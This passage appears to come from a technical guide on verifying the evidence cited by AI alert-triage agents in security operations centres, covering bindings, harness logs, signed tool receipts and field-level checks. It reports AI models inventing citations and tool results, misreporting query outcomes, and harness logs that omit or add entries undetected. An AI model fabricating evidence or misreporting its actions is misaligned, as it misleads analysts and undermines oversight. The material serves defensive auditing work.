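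The other example pairs a real ATT&CK number, T1556.004, with the name of a different technique. Looking up the number in the catalogue would immediately show the mismatch.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that checks such details against outside sources, including VirusTotal, and lets human experts correct the drafts. They write that it raised the precision of indicator extraction by 26 percentage points, but their results table shows gains of about 2 to 5 points. The smaller figures are more believable, since GPT-4o started at a precision of 0.82 and could not gain 26 points. Even with the system, between 10% and 25% of the reported indicators were wrong.

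Research on ordinary summaries gives a rough idea of what share of errors are misreadings and what share are inventions when the model has the whole source text. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, includes a manual check of 100 false statements in summaries by the more capable models it tested. In 83% of them the model had mishandled the text it received, and in 17% it had added a fact from outside the text. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of the 17 additions. The researchers checked 50 more of that model's errors and found that 46% were outside facts.

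These figures are shares of known errors, so they don't measure how often a summary contains an error. They also come from a task in which the model always has the text it is summarizing. An agent investigating an alert may have to work from shortened or masked results, so the share of inventions among the errors in alert justifications could be well above 17%, even for a strong model. Checks therefore need to cover invented evidence as well as misread values.

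### Tests on incidents and alerts

Much less research exists on tasks closer to triage. *DeepFaith* (2026), a paper on model-written incident reports, cites a study by Kramer and colleagues as evidence that fully automatic incident summaries often omit key details and introduce factual errors, and that summaries are more reliable when a person takes part. *DeepFaith* gives no rate for either problem. "Factual error" could also mean several things, from an invented host name to a wrong conclusion about the attacker.

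Banstola and colleagues tested their agent on eight real tickets from the university SOC. The agent used gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ran on the SOC's own machines. Two researchers handled the tickets, each ticket once by hand and once with the agent, and timed both. The eight tickets took about 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent. The researchers had built the agent themselves, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the result.

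The researchers measured time and did not count false claims. The one wrong verdict they describe, on the supposed SQL injection, came from misinterpreting a real signature and real VirusTotal detections. The agent's published instructions tell it to inspect the web traffic, avoid relying too much on VirusTotal and question whether the signature fits. The researchers may have added that wording after the ticket arrived, but if it was already there, it did not prevent the error.

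Eight tickets were too few to show how often the agent invents evidence, even if someone had compared every report with the logs. An agent that invents evidence in 31% of its reports would still produce eight reports with none about one time in twenty. Finding no invented evidence in a trial this size therefore would not rule out a rate that no SOC would accept.

Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the alert tests in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*. They built a small laboratory network, attacked some of its machines with standard test tools, and collected 178 alerts, 104 from the simulated attacks and 74 false alarms. Eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3, classified each alert and gave it a priority. Several caught most of the attacks, but a simple statistical classifier had the best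 overall score for telling attacks from false alarms. All the models had trouble assigning priorities.

Rieger and colleagues instructed the DeepSeek models to include a short justification in each answer, but scored the answers by comparing the verdict and the priority with the labels. A good verdict score is weak evidence that the justifications are accurate, because a model can correctly call an alert malicious while citing an address that the alert does not contain. It can also quote the alert perfectly and still dismiss an attack. An organisation that accepts a triage product because its verdicts are accurate has not tested the evidence in the product's justifications.

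The models in this test also saw each alert alone, without the surrounding logs or any way to search for them. They could misquote the alert, but they had no query results to misreport. Three of the five faulty claims in the WS-114 case concern a query or a lookup, so this kind of test could not have produced them. A model that runs its own searches has more evidence to work with but also more chances to make mistakes, so a low error rate on isolated alerts would be weak evidence that an agent can be trusted.

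Evidence from production is even weaker. In *From Hallucinations to Reality*, a talk at a conference for universities, Goyal (2025) promised benchmarks of alert-investigation tools and listed "hallucinated attack paths" among their faults. The published abstract gives no figures and promotes an alternative from Goyal, a company founder. Google's count of investigated alerts measures use, not how many of the justifications were accurate.

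Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 people who produce and share threat intelligence at five organisations. Fifteen named the risk of unreliable outputs as one of the biggest hurdles to using AI, more than named cost or privacy. Only three used language models to analyse logs for this work, so most were reporting what they expected rather than errors they had seen.

### From one claim to a whole justification

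Even an accurate error rate for single claims would understate the share of justifications that contain a false claim. If each claim is false with probability *p* and the errors are independent, a justification with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The lowest nonzero error rate that Morales and colleagues found was 0.11%, and the highest was 4.8%. With six claims, as in the WS-114 example, 0.7% of justifications would contain a false claim at the lower rate and 26% at the higher. These figures are only illustrative, because extracting an address from code is a different task from justifying a verdict.

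The two rates also come from models that did the same task with the same prompt. Because the rates differ so much, an organisation can't safely rely on a rate from a study of another model, and a rate for its own model may not hold after an upgrade.

The formula's weakest assumption is probably that errors are independent, because an agent builds later claims on earlier results. If this makes errors cluster, fewer justifications would contain an error than the formula predicts from the same per-claim error rate, but those that do would tend to contain several. An analyst who finds one false claim would then have good reason to distrust the others in the same justification.

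## Recording evidence so that each claim can be traced

An analyst who doubts claim 2 about WS-114 has to open record E2 to check that Word started PowerShell. The SIEM contains no record called "E2", because the harness made up that label for one investigation so that the model could cite a record without writing its full identifier. A binding is the stored link between such a label and the record it names. If the harness discards its bindings when the investigation ends, the analyst has to guess which record E2 was, and a program can't check the claim.

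### What to save during the investigation

Bindings are enough for claims about single records, but claims 4 to 6 depend on a lookup and two queries, so the harness has to save each request and its result.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact query, as the SIEM ran it | "Searched for the same command" could describe several different queries |
| The time window, as two absolute times | "The last 7 days" covers different days tomorrow |
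| The time of execution | Events that reached the SIEM later look like events the model overlooked |
| The identifier of each returned record | Nobody can open the same record again |
| The raw response | A threat-intelligence answer may have changed by the time anyone checks it |
| Any error | A failed query looks like an empty result |
| Any truncation | Part of a result looks like all of it |

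Truncation is the easiest of these to miss, because a query can limit its own results before the harness shortens anything. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asked the SIEM for the ten most common values of a field. In one malware case, this left out the attacker's eleventh control server. The query ran without error, so nothing in the model's input showed that an address was missing.

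For each query, the harness should therefore save the number of rows that matched, the number the SIEM returned, and the number passed to the model. It should also keep the full response alongside the shortened version. If the host names in the result of Q1 were never passed to the model, its claim about 42 hosts is still false, but the harness needs to be changed as well as the model.

### A schema for one claim

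The table below shows what the harness might store for claim 2. The values are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Field | Value for claim 2 | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The software-deployment agent started PowerShell" | Model |
| Place in the justification | Sentence 2 | Harness |
| Cited label | E2 | Model |
| Reported value | Parent process: the deployment agent | Model |
| Bound record | Index endpoint-07, identifier k8Qx41, version 1 | Harness |
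| Value in that record | Parent process: winword.exe | Harness |
| Query | host = "WS-114" AND event_id = 1 | Harness |
| Time window | 08:45:00 to 09:20:00 UTC | Harness |
| Run at | 09:20:07 UTC | Harness |
| Rows | 31 matched, 31 returned, 31 shown to the model | Harness |
| Error | None | Harness |
| Raw response | File r-0003 and its SHA-256 hash | Harness |

The model supplies only the claim, the label and the value it reports. The harness supplies everything else, so a program can compare the reported value with the stored one without querying the model. For claim 3, the harness would have to leave the bound record empty because it never issued label E9. Claims 5 and 6 have no single record to bind, so they rely on the query, the counts and the raw response.

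A harness could instead make the model write out the SIEM's own identifier. Short labels leave less to copy, which matters in logs full of nearly identical rows. But they make some errors harder to detect, because E4 written in place of E2 still matches a real record, whereas a mistyped long identifier usually matches none. Storing the reported value next to the label helps catch these errors, since the wrong record will often contain a different value.

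The schema should include the claim's place in the justification. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took valid records of agent runs and swapped parts between them, so that each part was genuine but no longer belonged with the others. When a record held a citation and a separate execution log, their checks caught only 18% of the moved claims. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. The checks caught 99% when one hash tied together the claim's exact position, its source and the log of the run that produced it.

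The same thing could happen in a SOC without an attacker. An analyst or a script might reuse yesterday's justification for a similar alert, on a machine where the deployment agent did start PowerShell. The citation would open a real record and today's log would be intact, but the claim would have nothing to do with today's investigation.

In tests by Hu and colleagues, writing and checking the receipts took less than a millisecond per run. But a receipt only shows where a claim came from, not whether the source supports it. The researchers wrote 16 claims with valid receipts to fool a simple word-overlap test for support, and the test accepted all of them.

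### Free text, cited chunks and record identifiers

Published triage formats differ a lot in how much of this they keep. Elastic's *LLM-Based Attack Chain Triage by Host* (2026) is a ready-made detection rule that uses a model to judge several alerts together. It collects the open alerts on each host and selects hosts where at least three different detection rules have fired. It then joins the command lines, file paths, user names and other details into one text for the model. The model must answer on a single line with a verdict, a confidence score and a reason of at most 50 words, and the format has no place for a citation.

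The query loads each alert's identifier, version and index in its first line, but drops them when it groups the alerts by host. It also collects programs and parent programs in separate lists. If WS-114 had several alerts, the output could contain both PowerShell and Word without showing whether one had started the other. A reader could still search the SIEM by host and time, but would have to redo much of the investigation to check one sentence.

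The rule outputs only hosts that the model classifies as an attack or suspicious, with a confidence above 0.7. If the model classifies a host as harmless, the output leaves out the model's reason. This is less dangerous than an automatic dismissal, because the rule doesn't close the original alerts. But an organisation that wanted to study the model's false reasons for dismissal wouldn't find them in the output.

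Another Elastic feature, Attack Discovery, groups related alerts into a finding that describes a possible attack, and stores the alerts' identifiers with it. Elastic's *Triage Attack Discovery findings* advises analysts to treat each finding as a hypothesis and gives a query that retrieves the alerts by their identifiers. This is a clear improvement, because an analyst can open every alert behind a finding. But the identifiers are attached to the finding as a whole, so if one sentence looks doubtful in a finding that groups twelve alerts, the analyst may have to read all twelve.

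Systems that retrieve evidence in chunks can ask the model to cite the chunks it used. Cadet and colleagues gave the model seven chunks for each question, each marked with a filename. The prompt told the model to end its answer with a list of the files that supported it and not to invent filenames. When asked which host was infected in one malware case, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the correct address and cited four files, including one of intrusion alerts and two of logon data.

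A filename is easy to check, but it doesn't identify a specific log record. Most of the chunks were summaries, such as a count of 11 logon events for one user from one address. The published queries return only these totals, so someone would have to change the query and run it again to see a single logon. For a question about the attacker's servers, three of the seven chunks also had the same filename. The model's answer listed four addresses and two filenames, but its citation line didn't link each address to the file that supported it.

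| Format | What a reader can open | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Nothing | Which records the model used |
| Alert identifiers for a whole finding | The grouped alerts | Which alert supports which sentence |
| Cited chunks | Often a summary of many records | Which records it summarises, and which part of the answer it supports |
| Record identifiers for each claim | The exact record | Whether the record supports the claim |

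Chunks are still useful for questions about patterns, since no single record shows that one host contacted sixteen suspicious domains. For these questions, the binding should point to the saved query and its raw response, as it would for Q1.

### When the labels survive but the bindings don't

People often move a justification out of the system that produced it, for instance by copying it into a ticket. The text keeps its labels but may lose the bindings. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when they must investigate from such incomplete material.

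The study used saved runs from a simulated bank, where agents had carried out tasks such as paying a bill. Before each tool call, the agent had to list the labels of the inputs it was relying on, such as "in-3". A fixed rule selected 64 usable cases from 96 saved runs. Each case concerned one action and one value in it, such as the account number in a transfer.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the logs. They had to find the earlier records that contained the value, and say which of those records the agent had cited. Let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the set of labels the agent cited, and *m* the table that gives the record for each label. The correct answer to the citation question is then

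*H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*},

which means the records that both contain the value and appear among the agent's citations.

In 36 of the 64 cases, a reader could answer without the table, because the agent had cited nothing or the answer was empty whatever the labels meant. In the other 28, the only justified answer without the table was that the evidence was insufficient. Yun and colleagues counted any definite answer there as unsupported, even if it was correct.

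| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported answers | Justified "insufficient evidence" | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two missing answers in Luna's last row were wrong in other ways.

Without the table, Sonnet still found every earlier location of the value in all 64 cases, but it then usually assumed that the agent had cited the record where the value appeared. In one case, the agent sent money to an account whose number appeared in a bill, and cited "in-3". Sonnet named the bill as the cited record both with and without the table, but only the table showed that "in-3" meant the bill.

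It is reasonable to mark an unsupported answer as an error even when it is correct. Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers, 4 were wrong, and an analyst with the same material could not have told them from the other 22. In a SOC, a model would probably guess that E2 is the record of PowerShell starting, and it would probably be right. But the guess would be least useful when the original model had cited the wrong record, which is the error a check has to catch.

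Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of justified answers from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. The number of answers that matched the complete records rose much less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. The table therefore mainly gave the readers grounds for answers they were often already giving. When the researchers weighted the 13 underlying tasks equally, the gain in justified answers was 32 percentage points for Sonnet and 14 for Luna, but Luna's uncertainty range extended almost to zero.

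Replacing labels such as "in-3" with random ones did not work as well as the table. Luna's unsupported answers in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, perhaps because a random label gives the model less to guess from, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

A label without a binding seems to do some harm. In a separate comparison on the same 64 cases, the readers first saw only the tool log, without the agent's labels, and both correctly said in every case that they couldn't tell what the agent had cited. After the researchers added the agent's account with its labels, but no table, Sonnet gave 28 unsupported answers and Luna gave 27. An export that loses its bindings should therefore mark the labels as unresolved or leave them out.

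The researchers also wrote an ordinary program that searched for the exact value and looked up the labels in the table. It was correct in all 64 cases, with or without the table, because it reported insufficient evidence whenever it needed a missing binding. This perfect score is less impressive because the researchers had defined the correct answers by the same matching rules. But both models still made between 12 and 16 errors in 64 cases when they had the complete table, so a program should look up the labels instead.

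Asking a second model would not have solved the problem either. In 11 cases without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

The study covers only one simulated bank and one answer from each model in each condition, and no human investigators took part. The researchers removed the bindings on purpose, so their figures don't measure how often real systems lose them.

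### Who should write the log

The harness should record the tool calls because it carries them out. If the model kept its own log, it could invent entries, much as the models in Gurram's runs invented tool results. Tsegai and colleagues separate these roles in their triage system, where one component requests evidence and another runs the searches and writes the results to an append-only ledger.

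*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to protect such entries from the model. For each call, the harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The output hash shows whether a saved response has changed, but it can't restore a lost one, so the raw response is still necessary.

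Basu tested the method on 1,800 written scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. The method caught 94% of the invented tool calls, 91% of the false claims that a search had found nothing, and 88% of the wrong counts. It also flagged 4% of the error-free scenarios. The 94% is surprisingly low, because each invented call cited a receipt that didn't exist, which a simple lookup should always catch.

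The published receipt format also has a flaw that affects claims like the one about Q1. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula omits the count. Implementations of this design should sign the count too, or recompute it from the saved response.

### A log can be intact and still incomplete

Many systems protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. Whoever writes the log could still change an entry and rebuild the chain, so an outside party needs to hold a copy of a recent hash.

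Even then, the chain covers only what the harness wrote. If the harness never records a query, the next entry links to the last recorded entry, and the chain is still valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log alone can't show whether the agent sent the fourth, because the log would look the same either way.

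Zhao also cites an experiment in which a harness's own hash chain revealed none of 28 planted faults, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all of them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in a preprint, *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes from whatever it had written.

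Meanwhile, a separate program logged the traffic between aider and the model, the processes that started, and the files that changed. The researchers compared this log with aider's own record, counting anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in aider's record as an addition. This comparison found all 28 faults.

That test was easier because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting any records and used a model from a different company. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

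It also found a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the coding harness SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither it nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. This doesn't seem typical of all harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

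In a SOC, a gap like this could make a check wrong in either direction. If the harness failed to record the hash lookup behind claim 4, the check would flag a real lookup as fabricated. If the harness lost the result that contradicted a benign verdict, the verdict would look better supported than it was. Reading the log more carefully is unlikely to help. When Dai and colleagues changed one entry in each of 115 records, one of the better model readers detected 49% of the changes, and human readers, judging in groups of three, detected 37%.

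None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made that assessment from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

A SOC may already have part of a second record. If the SIEM logs the searches it runs, that log can show whether the harness sent Q2 and with what time window. It won't show what the model received. To record that, the SOC would need a separate program between the harness and the model. That program's log would contain a lot of personal data, and Zhao recommends keeping only the fields a check needs and limiting who can read them.

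An outside log can also be incomplete. The one in the experiment could not capture the content of a run's last tool output, because the harness never sent that output back to the model. An outside log also gives little protection if the same administrator can rewrite both logs, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls. Every copy matched the outside log exactly.

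## Checking cited log records, process trees, hashes and threat-intelligence results

If the harness has saved its bindings and raw responses, a program can check most claims about single records without using a model. It opens the cited record, confirms it is the right one, and compares one field with the reported value. The claim is supported if the two match, contradicted if the right record contains a different value, and not checkable if there is nothing suitable to compare it with.

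### The procedure for one record

```
for each claim in split(justification):
    record = resolve(claim.label)
    if there is no record:
        NOT CHECKABLE  (label never issued, or record since deleted)
    else if the tenant, host or time is wrong:
        NOT CHECKABLE  (record belongs elsewhere)
    else if the record has no value in claim.field:
        NOT CHECKABLE  (field not logged)
    else if normalise(claim.value) = normalise(record[claim.field]):
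        SUPPORTED
    else:
        CONTRADICTED   (show the stored value)
```

The program must check the host before comparing the record with the claim. Otherwise a record of j.lee logging on to WS-141 would count as support for a claim about WS-114, because the user name matches. It must also check the tenant first (one customer's separate area in a shared SIEM), because a company that monitors several customers may find a WS-114 in more than one tenant. The time check should use the time of the event itself, since the SIEM may have received the record minutes or hours later.

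When the program marks a citation "not checkable", it should always give the reason, because some reasons are much more serious than others. If the harness never issued the cited label, the model fabricated the citation. But if the harness did issue the label and the SIEM has since deleted the record, the model did nothing wrong, and the saved raw response may still contain the value.

Splitting the text into claims is the hardest step to automate. The sentence "At 09:14 the software-deployment agent started PowerShell to install an update" contains a time, a parent process and a purpose. The record has fields for the time and the parent process but none for the purpose. The program should list the purpose as a separate claim and mark it as uncheckable. Otherwise, the purpose will appear to have passed the check with the other two.

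Sentences can also get lost at this step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. To score the answers, they removed the citation markers, split the remaining text into sentences, and had a language model discard sentences without a checkable claim. This filter kept only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences, because Haiku often wrote its evidence into the answer in a way that left little text once the markers were gone. In a SOC, a discarded sentence would escape every later check, so the analyst should be able to see which sentences the program skipped. Having the model fill in a claim schema avoids the splitting, but the model could still make a claim in its prose and omit it from the schema.

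The program should compare the value with a named field, not search the whole record for it. EventSentry's *Event ID 1* lists 23 fields for Sysmon's Process Create event, including Image for the program that started and ParentImage for the program that started it. Record E2 shows Word starting PowerShell. If the model had written that PowerShell started Word, a whole-record search would find both names and accept the claim.

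Searching for a value can turn up the wrong field when the same value occurs in many fields. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple program that linked each number in summaries of 20 basketball games to any statistic with the same value. The program chose the right statistic 35% of the time for one model's summaries and 46% for another's. Values also repeat often in logs, so a value search is likely to have similar trouble there.

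*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a small version of the whole procedure. After the model writes its rationale, a verifier checks that every cited label exists in the supplied evidence and that figures such as a total amount match the cited item. A verifier like this would catch E9, and would catch E2 if it compared process names as well as amounts.

The program should also compare the record in the SIEM with the copy that the harness saved. If the value the model cites matches the saved copy but not the SIEM, the model correctly quoted what it received, and either the harness introduced the error or the SIEM record changed later.

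### Which differences to ignore

Two systems often write the same value differently. Google Cloud's *收集 Microsoft Windows 系統監視器記錄*, a Chinese-language guide to collecting Sysmon logs, includes a sample event with a hash in capitals after a label, "SHA256=1BE51B16…". VirusTotal's guide to its Python client shows a SHA-256 hash in lower case with no label. If one file's hash were written in both forms, a plain text comparison would wrongly report a mismatch.

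Normalisation removes such differences before the comparison. It is safe if the two forms can only mean the same thing.

| Difference | Count as a match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "SHA256=1BE5…" and "1be5…", otherwise identical | Yes | Letter case has no meaning in hexadecimal, and the label only names the method |
| 10:14 in UTC+1 and 09:14 in UTC | Yes | They are the same moment |
| 203.0.113[.]7 and 203.0.113.7 | Yes | Analysts add the brackets to stop anyone clicking on the address |
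| The first eight characters of a hash and the full hash | No | The other 56 characters remain unchecked |
| svchost.exe and svch0st.exe | No | Attackers choose names that look like familiar ones |
| 10.0.0.5 and 10.0.0.50 | No | One address contains the other as text, but they are different machines |
| Base64 text in different letter case | No | The decoded data differs |

Time conversion is safe only if both time zones are known. If a justification gives a time of 10:14 without a zone, a program that tries several zones until one fits the record could hide an error of an hour. The program should report the time as not checkable, or the harness should require justifications to use UTC. Sysmon's timestamps are already in UTC, so when the record comes from Sysmon, only the justification's time zone can be unknown.

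Defanging means writing an address so that nobody can open it by accident, for instance with brackets around the dots or "hxxp" in place of "http". The program should restore the original address by reversing only a fixed list of these substitutions, because a rule that deleted all punctuation could turn two different addresses into the same string.

Letter case makes no difference in a hash or a domain name, but it does in Base64, the encoding of the PowerShell command on WS-114. For example, "QQ==" decodes to the letter A, but "qq==" does not. A program that converts every field to lower case would treat two different commands as identical if their encodings differed only in case.

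Normalisation matters more for some models than for others. Zhang and colleagues accepted a quote if it matched the source exactly or differed only in letter case, minor symbols or formatting. For Claude Opus 5, 99.5% of quotes matched exactly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% matched exactly and another 23.9% matched after normalisation, so a strict comparison would have rejected many quotes that were essentially correct. Zhang and colleagues also accepted an ellipsis within a quote. This is reasonable for a sentence from a medical guideline but risky for a command line, where the missing part could be the address the command contacts.

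Comparing only the first eight characters of a hash will miss any mistake the model makes in copying the rest. Two files rarely share those eight characters by accident, but an attacker could create a file whose hash starts with eight chosen characters in about four billion attempts, which is practical on an ordinary computer. A partial hash can still help an analyst find the right record, but the program should then show the full hash and report the model's version as incomplete.

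Fuzzy matching of file names is more dangerous because it allows the kind of difference that attackers rely on. Identical names don't prove much either. eqllib's *Microsoft Sysmon*, a field mapping for a query language, takes the parent process's name from the end of its path and keeps the full path in a separate field. A comparison of names alone would treat a svchost.exe in a user's download folder as the Windows program in System32. Legitimate tools can also be renamed, and TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation*, a guide from a security consultancy, notes that the hashes in Sysmon's process records help to detect them.

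### Process trees

Windows reuses process IDs, so a process's recorded parent ID may refer to an unrelated process that received the ID later, according to Microsoft's *Win32_Process class*. Microsoft suggests comparing creation times, because a process that started after its supposed child can't be the parent.

This test is not enough for stored logs, because they also include records of earlier processes that had the same process ID. For example, three processes on one machine could have had the ID 4120 in the same morning.

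| Process | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Installer | 08:05 | 08:20 |
| Word | 09:02 | 09:25 |
| Browser | 09:40 | Still running |

PowerShell started at 09:14 with 4120 as its parent process ID. Word was the only process with that ID at the time. The browser started too late to be the parent. The installer started before PowerShell, so creation time alone doesn't rule it out, but it had ended almost an hour earlier.

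A check that relies on process numbers should therefore look for the latest process on that host that had the parent's process number and started before the child. Even this rule fails if the log has no record of Word starting, because the check would then choose the installer and accept a false claim about a routine installation.

Sysmon's ProcessGuid identifier avoids the problem. Microsoft's documentation describes it as unique across a domain (a group of centrally managed Windows machines). Each Process Create record also contains the parent's identifier, the ParentProcessGuid. For every link in a claimed tree, the program should confirm that the child's ParentProcessGuid equals the parent's ProcessGuid.

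Confirming a process chain requires matching unique process identifiers, because different processes can share a program name. Suppose a justification claimed that the deployment agent started cmd.exe, a Windows command shell, which then started PowerShell. The log might show that the deployment agent started one cmd.exe process and Word started another, and that the second cmd.exe then started PowerShell. A check that compared only names would accept the claimed chain, even though its two links involve different cmd.exe processes.

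The eqllib mapping stores the parent's process ID as "ppid" and its unique identifier as "unique_ppid", names that can be confused. A query that joins records on "ppid" instead of "unique_ppid" will run without an error but may return false links.

*Process events*, a guide to Sysmon's records, explains that Sysmon creates the ProcessGuid and Windows does not, so logs from other products may not have one. In that case, the program can combine the host, the process number and the exact creation time. A contributor to *Structure of process GUIDs used in Sysmon ETW events*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, considers the process number and creation time together essentially unique on one machine.

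The same contributor worked out that a ProcessGuid seems to consist of part of the machine's identifier, followed by the process's creation time in seconds and a counter. The sample event in Google Cloud's guide fits this description. The time in its ProcessGuid decodes to 06:34:03 UTC on 13 September 2021, which matches the event's timestamp to the second. The parent's ProcessGuid begins with the same part of the machine's identifier and decodes to a time almost five days earlier, as one would expect if the parent had been running since the machine last started.

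A program could use this structure to catch invented identifiers, because a model that made one up would probably get the time wrong. But the forum contributor was asking Microsoft to settle on a structure and publish it, so a mismatch should prompt a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

If the parent process has no record of its own, a reviewer can't check the tree beyond that point, although the child's record still includes the parent's name and command line. Parent records are likely to be missing after Sysmon is installed or its version is changed. For example, Microsoft requires organisations to uninstall standalone Sysmon before they enable the version now built into Windows. A process that starts between the two steps will probably have no Process Create record from Sysmon.

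### Hashes

A claim about a hash needs separate checks that the hash is correct and that it belongs to the file in question.

Before comparing two hashes, the program should confirm that the same algorithm produced both. It should then remove any label, ignore letter case, and require all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash to match. If the algorithms differ, a VirusTotal lookup can link two hashes of the same file, which comparing the strings cannot do. VirusTotal accepts SHA-256, SHA-1 and MD5 hashes, and the example in its Python guide looks up a file by its MD5 hash and receives the SHA-256 hash in return. A link from an MD5 hash is weaker than a direct match, because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

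Confirming which file a hash belongs to takes more work. The program needs a record for the right host that contains both the hash and the file's full path. It also has to check when the hash was calculated, because someone may have replaced the file after it ran. A hash calculated at noon may not match the file that ran at 09:14.

For a script, the most likely mistake is to use PowerShell's hash from the process record instead of the script's hash. Even if the model copied this hash and reported the lookup result correctly, the result would be for the wrong file. This mistake helps an attacker who runs a malicious script through PowerShell, because PowerShell has a good reputation.

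### Threat-intelligence results

A file can have no malicious detections on a reputation service for several reasons. VirusTotal's *Analyses object* lists the possible results from each engine (a security vendor's scanner). An engine returns "harmless" if it classifies the file as not malicious and "undetected" if it reaches no verdict. It can also time out, fail, or not support the file type. None of these results counts as malicious, so "0 malicious" means little until the program has checked the other counts.

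The results also depend on the status of the analysis. The analysis object has no results while an item is queued and only partial results while the analysis is running. A file with no detections during the analysis may have several a minute later.

| What the service returned | What the model may write | What the model may not write |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | "The service has no report on this hash" | "No detections" or "clean" |
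| Completed, with no malicious or suspicious results and some "undetected" | "No engine flagged the file" | "Known good" |
| A positive judgement that the file is not malicious | "Known good, according to" the named engine or service | "The activity was harmless" |
| Queued, or only failures and unsupported types | "No usable result" | "No detections" |

Other services make similar distinctions in different words. Kaspersky's lookup service has separate file statuses for "Clean", "No threats detected" and "Not categorized", and it shows a file in grey if it has too little information. The program, not the model, should translate each service's exact terms into the categories above, because "clean" may be a defined term in one service and a loose paraphrase in another. In VirusTotal's example for a web address, most engines in the "harmless" category return "clean", while an engine in the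 "undetected" category returns "unrated".

A file's good reputation doesn't show that its use was harmless, because attackers often use legitimate programs, including PowerShell.

The program should first compare the claim with the saved response to check whether the model reported the result correctly. It should then make a fresh lookup to check whether the result still holds.

| Saved response | Fresh lookup | Result of the check |
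|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the claim | Same | Supported |
| Agrees with the claim | Different | Supported as a report of the original lookup; the analyst needs the new result |
| Disagrees with the claim | Any | Contradicted |
| Missing | Any | Not checkable; fabricated if a complete transcript shows no lookup |

A reviewer checking whether the model misquoted a threat-intelligence result should use the saved response, even if a new lookup returns something different. If the saved response was "not found" and the new one is "harmless", a model that wrote "harmless" at the time had no basis for it. Counting the claim as supported because it matches the new result would hide an error that the model might repeat in a case where the later result is "malicious".

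VirusTotal's file reports include dates that can help explain why a new lookup differs from the saved response. If someone first submitted the file after the original lookup, the earlier "not found" was probably genuine. If the last analysis date is later than the one in the saved response, the engines have scanned the file again. If that date is unchanged but the counts differ, an analyst should check whether someone altered the saved response or whether the two lookups were for different files.

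### The first four claims about WS-114

**Claim 1 is that user j.lee was logged on.** Record E1 shows that j.lee logged on to WS-114 at 08:52 UTC. The label, host and user name all match. The record alone doesn't show that j.lee was still logged on when PowerShell started at 09:14. The program can look for a logoff between those times, but finding none would be weak evidence if WS-114 didn't send all its logoff records.

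The process record E2 allows a better test because it contains the LogonGuid, Sysmon's session identifier. According to *Process events*, the system doesn't reuse a LogonGuid, but it can reuse the shorter LogonId, which E2 also contains. If E1 comes from a different log that has only the LogonId, the program can join the two records on LogonId, host and time. Here they match, so the claim is supported. PowerShell ran in j.lee's session, although this doesn't show that j.lee started it on purpose.

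**Claim 2: The software-deployment agent started PowerShell.** Record E2 exists, and it comes from the right host and time. To check the parent process, the program needs the path of the file that the model calls "the software-deployment agent". The SOC can supply a list of approved tools with their full paths. Without that list, an analyst has to judge whether the model's description matches the path in the record.

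The list gives the agent's path, but the ParentImage field in E2 ends in winword.exe. The ParentProcessGuid leads to Word's own Process Create record, which confirms the link. These records contradict the claim, and the program shows the analyst the stored path next to the model's wording.

**Claim 3: A deployment job began at 09:12.** The claim cites E9, a label the harness never issued, so the citation is fabricated and the claim is not checkable. A deployment job may still have begun then, and an analyst can search the deployment system's log to find out.

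The program should not repair the citation by looking for a record that fits. It might find a deployment job on another machine at 09:12, or a job on WS-114 the day before, and attach evidence that the model never used. Even if a perfect match showed that the claim was true, the original citation would still be false.

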